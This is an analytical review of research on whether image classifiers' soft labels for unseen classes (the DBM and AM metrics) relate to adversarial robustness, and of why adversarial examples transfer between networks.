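DBM is named after the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard score for clusterings. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) explains that the index considers both the similarity within clusters and the similarity between them. DBM considers only the similarity within clusters. Its square is the variance of the soft labels, which, unlike Galanti and colleagues' measure of collapse, ignores the distance to other classes.

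### The Amalgam Metric

To compute AM, a researcher also needs a standard classifier, which has trained on all $N$ classes. Both classifiers receive the same images of the class that only the standard one has learned:

$$\mathrm{AM}=\frac{\lVert H'-H\rVert_1}{N-1},\qquad H=\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j,\qquad H'=\sum_{j=1}^{n}z'_j$$

As before, $z_j$ is the soft label from the classifier that never saw the class. The label $z'_j$ comes from the standard classifier, with the entry for that class removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. $H$ and $H'$ are the sums of $z_j$ and $z'_j$ over all images. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between $H$ and $H'$ across the classes.

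For example, a standard classifier might score a panda image 0.90 for panda, 0.05 for bear, 0.04 for zebra and 0.01 for bird. Removing the panda score and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 leaves 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the other classifier gives 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the absolute differences add up to 0.20. If the classifiers give these same scores for each of 100 images, AM is 100 × 0.20 / 3, or about 6.7.

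The two versions of the study interpret AM differently. In the preprint, Kotyan and colleagues treat the standard classifier's mixture as an approximate "ground truth", so a low AM means the other classifier predicted the right mixture. In the journal version, they take a low AM to mean that the network relies more on general features found across the dataset than on special features of one class, and a high AM to mean the reverse.

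Both interpretations rely on the small probabilities that the standard classifier gives to the wrong classes. The usual training loss for a picture of a panda depends only on the probability of "panda", so it does not determine how the network divides the rest between bear and zebra. That division can still be informative. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) describes how one network can learn from another's soft labels, partly because the probabilities of wrong classes reflect how much an image resembles those classes. The standard classifier's mixture therefore gives clues about resemblance, but it is weaker evidence than a ground truth.

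The journal version also treats any AM above zero as evidence that the network learned special features from training on a class. But two classifiers trained on the same classes from different random starting points would also give slightly different outputs. Measuring that difference would show how much of AM comes from the missing class.

Adding up the soft labels before comparing them has two further effects. First, opposite errors can cancel. If one classifier labels the first panda a bear and the second a zebra, and the other classifier does the reverse, their totals are equal and AM is zero, even though the classifiers disagree about both images.

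Second, AM grows with the number of images. In the panda example, 1,000 images would raise it from 6.7 to 67 with no change in the answers. The same average disagreement therefore gives an AM about 2.25 times as high on Sub-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Dividing by $n$ would remove this dependence on dataset size. The dependence does not affect comparisons between architectures on the same dataset.

AM also depends on rescaling the remaining probabilities after deleting the entry for the learned class. A standard classifier usually gives that class nearly all the probability, so without rescaling, $H'$ would be almost zero and AM would be close to $n/(N-1)$, which is 667 for CIFAR-10. The preprint reports an AM of 655 for ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the journal version reports 234 with the same formula. A missing rescaling step in the preprint would explain the difference, though other changes could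 too. The AM scores for Fashion-MNIST and Sub-ImageNet did not change between versions, so they may not be comparable with the new CIFAR-10 scores even after division by $n$.

### Consistent answers can be uninformative

A low DBM shows that the answers are similar, but not that they describe the unseen class. The table gives the DBM for four hypothetical classifiers, each with nine seen classes.

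| Answers to images of the unseen class | DBM |
|---|---|
| Every image gets a probability of 1/9 for each seen class | 0 |
| Every image gets a probability of 1 for the same class | 0 |
| Half the images get a probability of 1 for one class, half for another | 0.71 |
| The images are split evenly over all nine classes, each with a probability of 1 | 0.94 |

The first classifier has a perfect score even though it gives every image the same answer and extracts no information from any of them. The second also has a perfect score, whether it calls every truck an automobile or a frog. Kotyan and colleagues note that a dense cluster doesn't necessarily mean the network has assigned the unseen class to a single seen class. DBM alone does not distinguish that case from a mixture of seen classes. The last row shows the highest DBM possible with nine classes.

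AM detects some of these cases, because a constant output may differ from the standard classifier's mixture. But if the standard classifier also divides its remaining probability equally, both metrics are zero and neither classifier's output shows any resemblance between the unseen class and the seen ones.

Real networks drift towards constant answers in some conditions. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs generally moved towards the best answer a network could give without using the input. With nine equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 1/9 for each class. They traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals and the network's constant terms dominated the output.

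*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes this fallback as in some ways more dangerous than visibly extreme outputs, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant.

Kang and colleagues studied changes such as added noise and rotation, which leave the correct label among the seen classes, so their results do not show that the same thing happens with unseen classes. They also found exceptions, including adversarial examples. Kotyan and colleagues reported DBM scores above zero, so the output is not completely constant. But even a partial drift toward a constant output would lower DBM without making the features any richer.

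Label smoothing is a more direct example of tight clusters with less information. This training method takes a small amount from the correct class's target of 1 and divides it equally among all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing pulls the training images of each class into tighter clusters and erases much of the information about how they resemble other classes.

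They demonstrated the loss of information by training a smaller network on a larger one's soft labels for handwritten digits. Switching the larger network from dropout, another training aid, to label smoothing reduced its error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the smaller network's error from 0.74% to 0.91%. Kornblith and colleagues also cite earlier work in which label smoothing made features less useful for other tasks. These results concern seen classes and feature transfer, but they show that tighter clusters can come with less useful information.

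### Confidence affects the score

DBM also depends on a network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen class. For example, a classifier with two seen classes might produce scores before softmax, called logits, of (2, 0) for one image of an unseen class and (0, 2) for another. The soft labels are then (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88), and DBM is 0.54.

Dividing every logit by 4 changes the soft labels to (0.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.62) and lowers DBM by two-thirds, to 0.17, without improving the features or the robustness. The classifier still chooses the first class for the first image and the second class for the second. Its decision boundary, where the two scores are equal, has not moved, so the smallest perturbation an attacker would need to change an answer is the same.

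Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, called the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature increases a classifier's uncertainty without changing which class it chooses. At a temperature of 4, the panda's original mixture of 0.60 bear, 0.39 zebra and 0.01 bird becomes 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The panda now appears much more birdlike, although the network's features are the same.

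Differences in confidence between real networks could therefore affect comparisons based on DBM. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). On CIFAR-100, the gap was 4.9% for LeNet, a small early network, and 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet, which was overconfident. On CIFAR-10, which most of the Raw Zero-Shot comparisons use, the gaps were closer, at 3.0% and 4.6%.

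Defences against adversarial examples can change confidence too. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks with ordinarily trained counterparts and found that the robust networks were generally less confident, even on unaltered images. Both studies measured confidence on seen classes, but if the same differences extend to unseen classes, they could lower DBM on their own.

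Some differences in confidence may be meaningful. A classifier that divides a panda between bear and zebra arguably describes it better than one that is certain it is a bear. But temperature scaling makes the predictions for every image more mixed, including pictures of ordinary bears. A fairer comparison would first use held-out images of seen classes to choose a temperature for each network that matched its confidence to its accuracy as closely as possible. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling this way to remove a factor that can hide other differences between networks.

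### One unseen class at a time

The flower test measures whether a network can tell several unseen classes apart, whereas DBM scores each unseen class separately. If a network gave every panda and every skunk the soft label 0.60 bear, 0.39 zebra and 0.01 bird, each class would have a perfect DBM of 0, but the soft labels would not distinguish a panda from a skunk.

DBM could also make a good representation look poor. Sub-ImageNet's "ball" class includes both golf balls and rugby balls, and a network with detailed features might give them different mixtures, which would raise DBM. In the preprint, Kotyan and colleagues expected each class to have a single mixture, so they looked for separate clusters within an unseen class and treated them as a sign of poorer representation. For a varied class, several clusters could instead reflect real differences between its members.

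Kotyan and colleagues state several limits of their work. They assume that an architecture will treat all unseen classes consistently because these come from the same dataset as the seen ones, and they leave unseen classes from other datasets to future work. They also leave open how the relationship between the removed class and the remaining ones affects the result. This could matter on CIFAR-10, where trucks closely resemble automobiles but frogs have no such obvious match among the other classes. A low DBM for trucks might reflect that resemblance more than feature quality.

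A final limit of the Raw Zero-Shot test is that it removes only one class at a time. The soft labels for unseen trucks and unseen frogs therefore come from two separately trained classifiers with different lists of possible answers, so comparing the labels would not show whether either network can tell trucks from frogs. Removing both classes from the same network's training set would make it possible to test this.

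## Do the Raw Zero-Shot results link unseen classes to adversarial attacks?

The Raw Zero-Shot results only weakly support a link between unseen classes and adversarial attacks. Adversarial training usually made a network's answers to unseen classes more consistent, as the proposed connection predicts, but lower confidence could have had the same effect. When Kotyan and colleagues compared their two metrics with the size of adversarial perturbations, the relationship was in the predicted direction for DBM but mostly in the opposite direction for AM.

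### Networks, attacks and defences

Kotyan and colleagues tested twelve network designs: two on Fashion-MNIST, eight on CIFAR-10 and two on Sub-ImageNet.

Kotyan and colleagues attacked the standard classifiers, which had trained on all ten classes, with five methods. The fast gradient method, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD) keep the perturbation within a size limit, which they set at 8 brightness levels out of 255 for the colour images. DeepFool and NewtonFool have no fixed limit, but adjust an image repeatedly to change the network's prediction with as small a perturbation as possible.

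On CIFAR-10, the researchers also measured DBM and AM for networks with six defences. Adversarial training, label smoothing and added Gaussian noise change how a network learns. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels in an image, spatial smoothing blurs it slightly, and thermometer encoding rewrites each pixel value as a string of binary digits. The researchers ran the five attacks only on undefended networks, so in their argument about defences they assume that each one works.

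### Undefended networks

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, from the lowest DBM to the highest. The metrics come from the journal version and the attack results from the preprint. The last two columns give the average L2 size of the perturbations, with brightness measured from 0 to 255.

| Network | DBM | AM | Images fooled by PGD | L2 size, fast gradient | L2 size, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
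| CapsNet | 0.43 | 97 | 84% | 209 | 258 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 116 | 89% | 152 | 132 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 417 | 89% | 160 | 613 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 315 | 52% | 120 | 478 |
| VGG | 0.61 | 271 | 95% | 181 | 652 |
| Network in Network | 0.63 | 186 | 74% | 140 | 493 |
| AllConv | 0.64 | 150 | 69% | 156 | 487 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 234 | 55% | 125 | 459 |

CapsNet, which passes information between groups of neurons called capsules, has the best score on both metrics, and LeNet comes second. Kotyan and colleagues point out that both networks are much shallower than the rest, so greater depth does not guarantee better features for unseen classes. However, two shallow networks are too few to separate the effect of depth from other differences, such as CapsNet's unusual architecture and the lower accuracy of both networks.

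On the other two datasets, the designs barely differed. On Sub-ImageNet, DBM was 0.56 for Inception v3 and 0.55 for ResNet-50. On Fashion-MNIST, a small convolutional network had the better DBM and a simple fully connected network had the better AM.

If better features for unseen classes made networks robust, attacks on networks with a low DBM would succeed less often and need larger perturbations. LeNet contradicts this, since PGD fooled it on 89% of images, compared with 55% for ResNet, which has one of the worst DBM scores. Across all eight networks, the correlation between DBM and PGD's success rate is −0.46, so networks with a lower DBM, meaning more consistent answers, tended to be easier to fool.

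The results for perturbation size are mixed. The correlation between DBM and L2 size is −0.74 for the fast gradient method, as the claim predicts, but it shrinks to −0.28 without CapsNet. For DeepFool it is +0.62, the opposite sign to the one predicted. None of these figures is reliable with only eight networks.

Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, tested seven of the eight designs with two more attacks that don't need the network's gradients. One changes a few pixels by any amount, and the other changes every pixel by up to a set number of brightness levels. LeNet was again the most fragile. Changing a single pixel fooled it on 58% of the images tried, compared with 9–21% for the other networks.

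CapsNet was the hardest network to fool when the attacker could change ten pixels, with 57% of attacks succeeding. When the attacker could instead shift every pixel by up to ten levels, 97% of attacks on CapsNet succeeded, compared with 74% on DenseNet.

Kotyan and Vargas attribute LeNet's fragility to its low accuracy and simplicity. LeNet classified 74% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95% for WideResNet, so LeNet's fragility could hide a real benefit from better features. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the preprint, in which Kotyan and colleagues suggest that accurate deep networks are less robust because their representations are worse. If so, LeNet should have been more robust than the deep networks.

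### Defended networks

Adversarial training produced the clearest result in favour of the link. The table shows the journal version's scores for ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | DBM | AM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 234 |
| Adversarial training | 0.43 | 87 |
| Label smoothing | 0.52 | 593 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.64 | 267 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.63 | 226 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.65 | 200 |
| Thermometer encoding | 0.65 | 532 |

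Adversarial training lowered DBM in seven of the eight designs and AM in seven, though not the same seven. The size of the effect varied widely. VGG's DBM fell only from 0.63 to 0.61, which could easily be chance.

Kotyan and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that adversarial defences in general improve the transfer of features to unseen classes. The four weaker defences raised DBM in 26 of 32 comparisons, mostly by small amounts, and lowered it in only five. The researchers describe these defences as having little effect on DBM. A narrower version of the claim fits better, because adversarial training, the strongest of the six defences, also lowered ResNet's DBM the most.

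The paper also cites low p-values as evidence that defences affect feature transfer. These come from paired t-tests comparing the ten class scores with and without a defence. A low p-value indicates a consistent change, which could be for better or worse. Thermometer encoding, for example, raised AM in all eight designs with p-values that round to zero.

The two metrics also give conflicting results for label smoothing, which lowered ResNet's DBM but more than doubled its AM. Kotyan and colleagues count a defence as an improvement if it leads a network to learn "more general/special features". Under this rule, either a rise or a fall in AM can support the claim.

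Kotyan and Vargas found that adversarial training helped a ResNet against only one of their two attacks. It reduced the success rate from 71% to 12% when the attacker could shift every pixel by up to three levels, but an attack that could change ten pixels by any amount succeeded 85% of the time without the training and 86% with it. The training had used PGD examples with small changes to every pixel, so the network seems to have learned to resist that type of change. If adversarial training worked by giving a network better general features, it should help against many kinds of attack.

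### Lower confidence could explain the fall in DBM

DBM falls when a network spreads its probabilities more evenly, even if its features stay the same. The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a network replaces a fraction $a$ of every soft label $z$ with equal probabilities for all seen classes, written $u$:

$$z' = (1-a)z + au \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{DBM}' = (1-a)\,\mathrm{DBM}$$

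The average soft label moves the same way, so every distance from the average is multiplied by $1-a$. With $a = 0.32$, ResNet's DBM would fall from 0.63 to 0.43, which matches the full drop from adversarial training. With nine seen classes, a top probability of 95% would become 68%, and no image's predicted class would change.

Grabinski and colleagues found that robust networks were less confident than ordinary ones even when they gave wrong answers on CIFAR-10. This matters because any answer a classifier gives for an image of an unseen class is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because some of the robust networks had also trained on extra images that the ordinary ones did not receive.

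Label smoothing lowers confidence by design. If a smoothing of 0.1 carried over exactly to unseen classes, ResNet's DBM would fall from 0.63 to 0.57, which is about half of the reported drop to 0.52.

Confidence may also help explain why CapsNet and LeNet scored well. In the preprint, Kotyan and colleagues report that PGD lowered ResNet's probability for the correct class by 0.94 on average, so that probability must have been close to 1 before the attack. The drop was 0.72 for LeNet and 0.48 for CapsNet, the two smallest on CIFAR-10. These networks were probably less confident from the start, though a smaller drop can also mean that the attack did less damage.

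The VGG result is the best evidence against this objection. Adversarial training should also have lowered VGG's confidence, yet its DBM hardly changed, so the metric does not automatically fall with confidence. The objection also does not rule out a change in the features. The question remains open because Kotyan and colleagues did not match the networks' confidence before comparing their DBM scores.

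### Correlations with perturbation size

To test the link with attacks, Kotyan and colleagues correlated each metric with the size of adversarial perturbations, separately for each combination of network and attack. Each correlation uses ten points, one for each class, pairing the metric when that class was left out of training with the average L2 size of the perturbations on its images. Twelve networks and five attacks give 60 correlations for each metric.

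A larger perturbation normally means a class was harder to attack. Lower scores are better on both metrics, so the correlations should be negative if the claim is true.

| | DBM | AM |
|---|---|---|
| Negative correlations | 60 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Positive correlations | 0 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Correlations with p below 0.05 | 11, all negative | 36, all positive |

All the DBM correlations have the predicted sign, but most are weak, and their average is −0.43. Eleven have p below 0.05, and five of those come from WideResNet. Four more come from LeNet and ResNet under the basic iterative method and PGD, two attacks that give almost identical correlations throughout. The other two come from CapsNet and Inception v3, both under the fast gradient method.

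The low number of significant results is not strong evidence against the claim. With ten points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 to reach p below 0.05. If the true correlation were −0.43, only about one test in four or five would be significant, which is close to the observed 11 in 60.

The 60 correlations that agree in sign are also not independent. Each network's ten DBM scores are used in five of them, and the eight CIFAR-10 networks all use the same ten classes. If some classes are harder than others for every network, the evidence is closer to three independent results, one per dataset. Three unrelated correlations would all be negative by chance one time in eight.

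The AM results are stronger and have the wrong sign. Of the 24 AM correlations for DeepFool and NewtonFool, the two attacks designed to find small perturbations, 18 are positive with p below 0.05. Classes with a worse AM therefore tended to receive larger perturbations.

Kotyan and colleagues do not discuss this conflict. In the note to their correlation table, they say that a higher absolute value means a stronger relationship, which ignores the sign. They use only DBM to support the link with adversarial attacks in their conclusion, whereas they had cited both metrics in the preprint. They had also described five AM correlations there as anomalies. Those five are the only negative AM correlations, and so the only ones that agree with the prediction.

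One possible defence is to interpret perturbation size differently. In the preprint, Kotyan and colleagues describe the average L2 size as a measure of an attack's impact. If a larger perturbation meant a more damaging attack, the positive AM correlations would support the claim. But all 60 DBM correlations would then contradict it, so the two metrics conflict under either interpretation.

The preprint contains better evidence for AM. It compares AM with the amount of probability an attack removes from the correct class, and the two should correlate positively if the claim is true. Of the 60 correlations, 59 are positive and 49 have p below 0.05. However, confidence could again be responsible. An attack can remove more probability from classes where the network starts out confident, and AM also tends to be larger when soft labels are less evenly spread.

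### Differences between classes

The claim is about networks, but the correlations compare classes. Frogs might be easier than cats for a network to handle, both as an unseen class and under attack. This would produce the predicted correlation within that network without showing that networks with better features are more robust.

The two measurements in each point also come from different classifiers. For cats, DBM comes from a classifier trained without cats, while the perturbation size comes from one trained with them. Both measurements use the same architecture and the same pictures of cats.

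Other experiments suggest that the images themselves affect how easily a network is fooled. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) compared six adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10 and found the same weak classes in all of them. Birds, deer and dogs had below-average accuracy, and the networks mistook other images for cats especially often. Under a PGD attack, deer had the lowest accuracy. Kotyan and Vargas found a similar pattern in undefended networks, which were easier to fool on images of birds and cats than on images of frogs and trucks.

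Medi and colleagues suggest that cats are a difficult class because pictures of cats vary so much. This kind of variety could also explain the negative DBM correlations. A varied class would receive scattered soft labels when left out of training, which raises DBM. Some of its images would also probably lie close to other classes, where a small perturbation can change the prediction. Kotyan and colleagues leave the study of individual classes to future work.

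### Weak attacks

The attack results may be unreliable. PGD uses a network's gradients and could shift every colour value by up to 8 levels, yet it fooled ResNet on only 55% of images. Kotyan and Vargas fooled the same design on 74% of images with a limit of 3 levels and no gradients, so PGD must have missed many adversarial examples within its limit. They also noticed that ResNet and DenseNet looked much more robust against the older attacks than against their own attacks.

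DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet were also strangely large, with an average L2 size of 459, while NewtonFool fooled almost as many images with an average of 52. DeepFool's perturbations were therefore far larger than the smallest that would work, so its results are a poor measure of how robust each class was.

Kotyan and colleagues explain in the preprint that they chose settings that favoured the L2 score over the success rate. This may explain the low success rates, but not DeepFool's large perturbations. Later research often uses AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes a version of PGD that adapts as it runs. Grabinski and colleagues counted a network as robust only if it had high accuracy under AutoAttack. Repeating the Raw Zero-Shot comparison with AutoAttack would give a more reliable ranking of the networks.

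### Differences between the two versions

Several results changed between the 2020 preprint and the 2022 journal version, and some of the changes affect the conclusions.

CapsNet's DBM without a defence is 0.43 in the preprint and in the journal version's main table of scores, but 0.10 in the journal's table of defences. All six defences give CapsNet a DBM between 0.15 and 0.23, so they appear to make it worse if its undefended score is 0.10 and better if it is 0.43. The other seven networks' undefended scores differ by no more than 0.03 between the two tables. CapsNet would have the lowest DBM either way, but whether defences improve or worsen its score is unknown.

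The reported effect of label smoothing on AM reversed between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, label smoothing lowered ResNet's AM from 655 to 539, which Kotyan and colleagues took as a sign of a better representation. In the journal version, it raised AM from 234 to 593. The score with label smoothing changed fairly little, so the reversal comes mainly from the new score for the undefended network. If the researchers rescaled the soft labels for one score and not the other, the comparison would be meaningless.

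Even if both scores are correct, label smoothing could raise AM without changing which features a network learns. Smoothing trains the standard classifier to divide the leftover probability equally among the wrong classes. The classifier trained without trucks gets no such training on pictures of trucks, and may still give most of them a high probability of "automobile". The two mixtures would then differ more than they do without smoothing.

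Feature squeezing lowered DBM in all eight designs in the preprint but only one in the journal version. A data error may explain the preprint's result. The preprint reports an average AM for ResNet of 655 without the defence and 590 (standard deviation 194) with it. If nine classes had kept a score of 655 and the tenth had been entered as zero, the average would be 589.5 and the standard deviation 196.5. Several other networks show the same pattern.

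The correlations between the metrics and perturbation size are identical in the preprint and the journal version, although the AM scores for CIFAR-10 changed greatly. The preprint's correlations may already have been based on the journal's scores. Otherwise, the journal's AM correlations for CIFAR-10 are out of date.

### Later studies of internal features

The same research group later examined networks' internal features instead of their soft labels in *k\* Distribution* (Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas, 2023). For each image, they sort all the others by their distance from it in the feature space and find the nearest one from a different class. That neighbour's position in the list is the image's $k^*$ value, which they divide by the number of images in the image's own class. A high value means that images of the same class surround the image.

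The researchers then look at how the values are distributed within each class. If most are low, with a skewness above 0.5, they call the class "fractured", meaning its images form several separate groups with other classes between them. If most are high, with a skewness below −0.5, the class forms one cluster.

They used this measure to compare standard and adversarially trained networks on the thousand ImageNet classes.

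| Network | Training | Accuracy | Fractured classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76% | 935 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 65% | 975 |
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 81% | 650 |
| WideResNet-50 | Adversarial | 69% | 895 |
| ViT-B | Standard | 76% | 652 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 73% | 823 |

Adversarial training broke up more classes in all three architectures. This seems to conflict with the Raw Zero-Shot results, in which adversarial training usually made the answers more consistent. But all the ImageNet classes were seen classes, and the measure uses neighbours in the feature space, so both results could be true.

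The 2024 study, *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Kotyan and colleagues compared networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, and found less fracturing in those with higher accuracy under attack. However, this study compared more robust networks with less robust ones, whereas the 2023 study compared robust networks with ordinary ones.

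Accuracy on ordinary images can explain both patterns. The adversarially trained networks in the 2023 study were both less accurate and more fractured than standard ones. In the 2024 study, fracturing also decreased as accuracy on ordinary images rose. More accurate networks may keep each class together better, whether or not they are robust.

The 2024 figures for CIFAR-10 are also hard to reconcile. Networks designed to resist L-infinity attacks had the lowest average skewness, 0.38, which suggests the least fracturing. But in the same table, these networks had more fractured classes than any other type, an average of 8.55 out of ten.

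Kotyan and colleagues used a separate set of CLIP models to study generalisation. Models with higher zero-shot accuracy generally had less fracturing, though exceptions included traffic signs and medical images. The researchers infer a relationship between generalisation and robustness from the two sets of results, but they measured robustness in one group of networks and zero-shot accuracy in another. Two abilities can each correlate with better clustering without correlating with each other, so a direct test would need both measurements on the same networks.

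### Robustness and stable representations

An attack can move an image far in a network's feature space without changing the network's prediction. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured these movements in 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Three had ordinary training, and 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths.

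Their main measure is the average distance an attack moves an image, divided by the typical distance between two unaltered images. They calculated it in a three-dimensional map of the features near the end of the network.

When each network faced the attack used in its own training, the L-infinity networks lost the least accuracy, so they appeared the most robust, but the distance measure ranked them last among the defended networks. At the highest strength, attacks moved their images by an average of 0.233 of the typical distance, more than in networks trained with either other attack.

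The disagreement arose largely because the attacks were not equally hard to withstand. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full limit, while the study's L-infinity attack changes only the most sensitive pixel that much. At medium strength, the fast gradient attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23 percentage points, and the L-infinity attack lowered it by under 6.

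When every network faced the same strong fast gradient attack, accuracy loss and movement corresponded much more closely. Networks trained on that attack lost 33 points of accuracy and had a movement of 0.206. The L-infinity networks lost 72 points and had a movement of 0.300, while the undefended networks lost 86 points and had a movement of 0.414. No adversarially trained network showed more movement than the undefended one in any of the 45 comparisons.

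Adversarial training therefore made the representations of seen digits more stable in these networks. Ismalej and colleagues did not leave out any digits, so their experiment cannot show whether greater stability comes with better features for unseen classes. They also note that their networks were small and that all the attacks were single-step.

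## Does the transfer of adversarial examples show that networks overfit?

Adversarial transfer shows that separately trained networks share weaknesses, but it does not show that overfitting causes them. It is evidence against overfitting to individual training images, but overfitting to the training classes remains one of several possible explanations.

The argument from transfer to class overfitting has five steps:

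1. If adversarial examples came from overfitting to particular training images, networks trained on different images should fail on different adversarial examples.
2. Networks trained on different images often fail on the same ones.
3. The main cause must therefore be something these networks have in common.
4. Networks trained for the same task have their list of classes in common.
5. The networks have therefore overfitted to those classes.

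The move from step 4 to step 5 is the weakest, because the networks usually also share a source of images, a training method and sometimes an architecture, and they may share features that really predict the classes. Step 2 needs care too, because the amount of transfer varies greatly between experiments.

### Networks trained on different images

Szegedy and colleagues tested step 2 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks A and B on one half of its 60,000 training images and network C on the other half. A and C had the same architecture, while B had larger layers. They then altered test images to fool one network at a time and showed each altered set to the other two networks.

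| Images altered to fool | Shown to | Training images | Error, smallest perturbations | Error, enlarged perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Same | 26% | 98% |
| B | A | Same | 6% | 96% |
| A | C | Different | 6% | 43% |
| B | C | Different | 5% | 22% |
| C | A | Different | 8% | 27% |
| C | B | Different | 8% | 50% |
| None (random noise) | Any | – | 2–3% | 3% |

The smallest perturbations that fooled the source network changed pixels by about 0.06 on average and had little effect on most of the other networks. Enlarging them to 0.1 raised the error to between 22% and 50% on networks that shared no training images with the source. Random noise of the same size caused less than 3% error. Step 2 therefore holds, at least for these small networks.

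But transfer was much stronger between the two networks trained on the same half. A's images fooled B more than twice as often as they fooled C, even though C shared A's architecture and B did not. Overfitting to individual images could explain part of that difference, so the experiment weakens the overfitting explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The random starting point of training matters less. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were wrong on 91% of images altered to fool the whole group and on 88% of images altered to fool only one member.

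*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a form of transfer whose causes operate mainly early in training, before networks usually overfit to individual images.

### Shared directions

Different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples and give them the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that overfitting cannot readily explain this, because networks that had each fitted accidental details should make different mistakes. They proposed that these networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from any large sample of the images, so the same perturbation directions fool it whichever sample it was trained on.

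To test the idea, they altered digits to fool a deep network, then tested two shallow networks on them. The first, a linear classifier, gave the same wrong digit as the deep network in 85% of the cases where both were wrong. The second, a radial basis function network, responds only to images near a stored centre and is far from linear. It agreed with the deep network in 54% of such cases. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, agreement would be 11%. Linear behaviour therefore seems to explain some of the agreement, but the second network's 54% is well above chance and needs another explanation.

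In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed that a perturbation can fool several classifiers without being designed for any of them. They computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted each digit a fixed distance towards the other class, which left the digits readable to people.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original digits | Accuracy, shifted digits |
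|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

This direction is a property of the data. A different sample of 3s and 7s would have nearly the same averages, which explains how networks trained on separate halves of MNIST can share a weakness. This explanation does not require deep networks to be exactly linear around each image, an assumption that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* contradicts.

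Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions two networks share. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near an image, and a perturbation needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of the most damaging one to cause an error. The largest possible number of perpendicular directions that achieve this is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right),$$

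where $d$ is the number of pixels and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If one-fifth of the full effect is enough, there are 25 such directions.

For two fully connected networks on MNIST, the researchers found an average of 44 directions that fooled the source network, of which 25 also fooled the target. The perturbations had an L2 size of up to 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18. Random combinations of the directions fooled the source on 99% of images and the target on 89%. For two convolutional networks, only about two of the 15 directions that fooled the source also fooled the target.

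In most comparisons, the decision boundaries of two classifiers were also closer to each other than either was to the starting image. This was true whether distance was measured from the image in an adversarial direction, a random direction or the direction of a real image from another class. The classifiers had learned similar functions overall, so their shared errors come partly from the same similarity that gives them the same correct answers.

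### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a broader account of what networks share. They argued that ordinary images contain patterns that reliably predict the class, even though a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Training reinforces the use of any pattern that improves accuracy, so networks use these patterns too.

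With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, a faint texture might average +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. If an attacker can shift the value by 1 with an invisible change, the feature indicates the wrong animal.

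Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to learn from. They took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and relabelled it as that class. A person would see a dog labelled "frog" and think the label was a mistake. The researchers then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

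In one version they chose each wrong class at random, which made the visible content of the images nearly useless for predicting the labels. In the other, they gave all images of one class the same wrong label, such as "frog" for every dog. This version is harder, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible content would call every dog in the test set a frog.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
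|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
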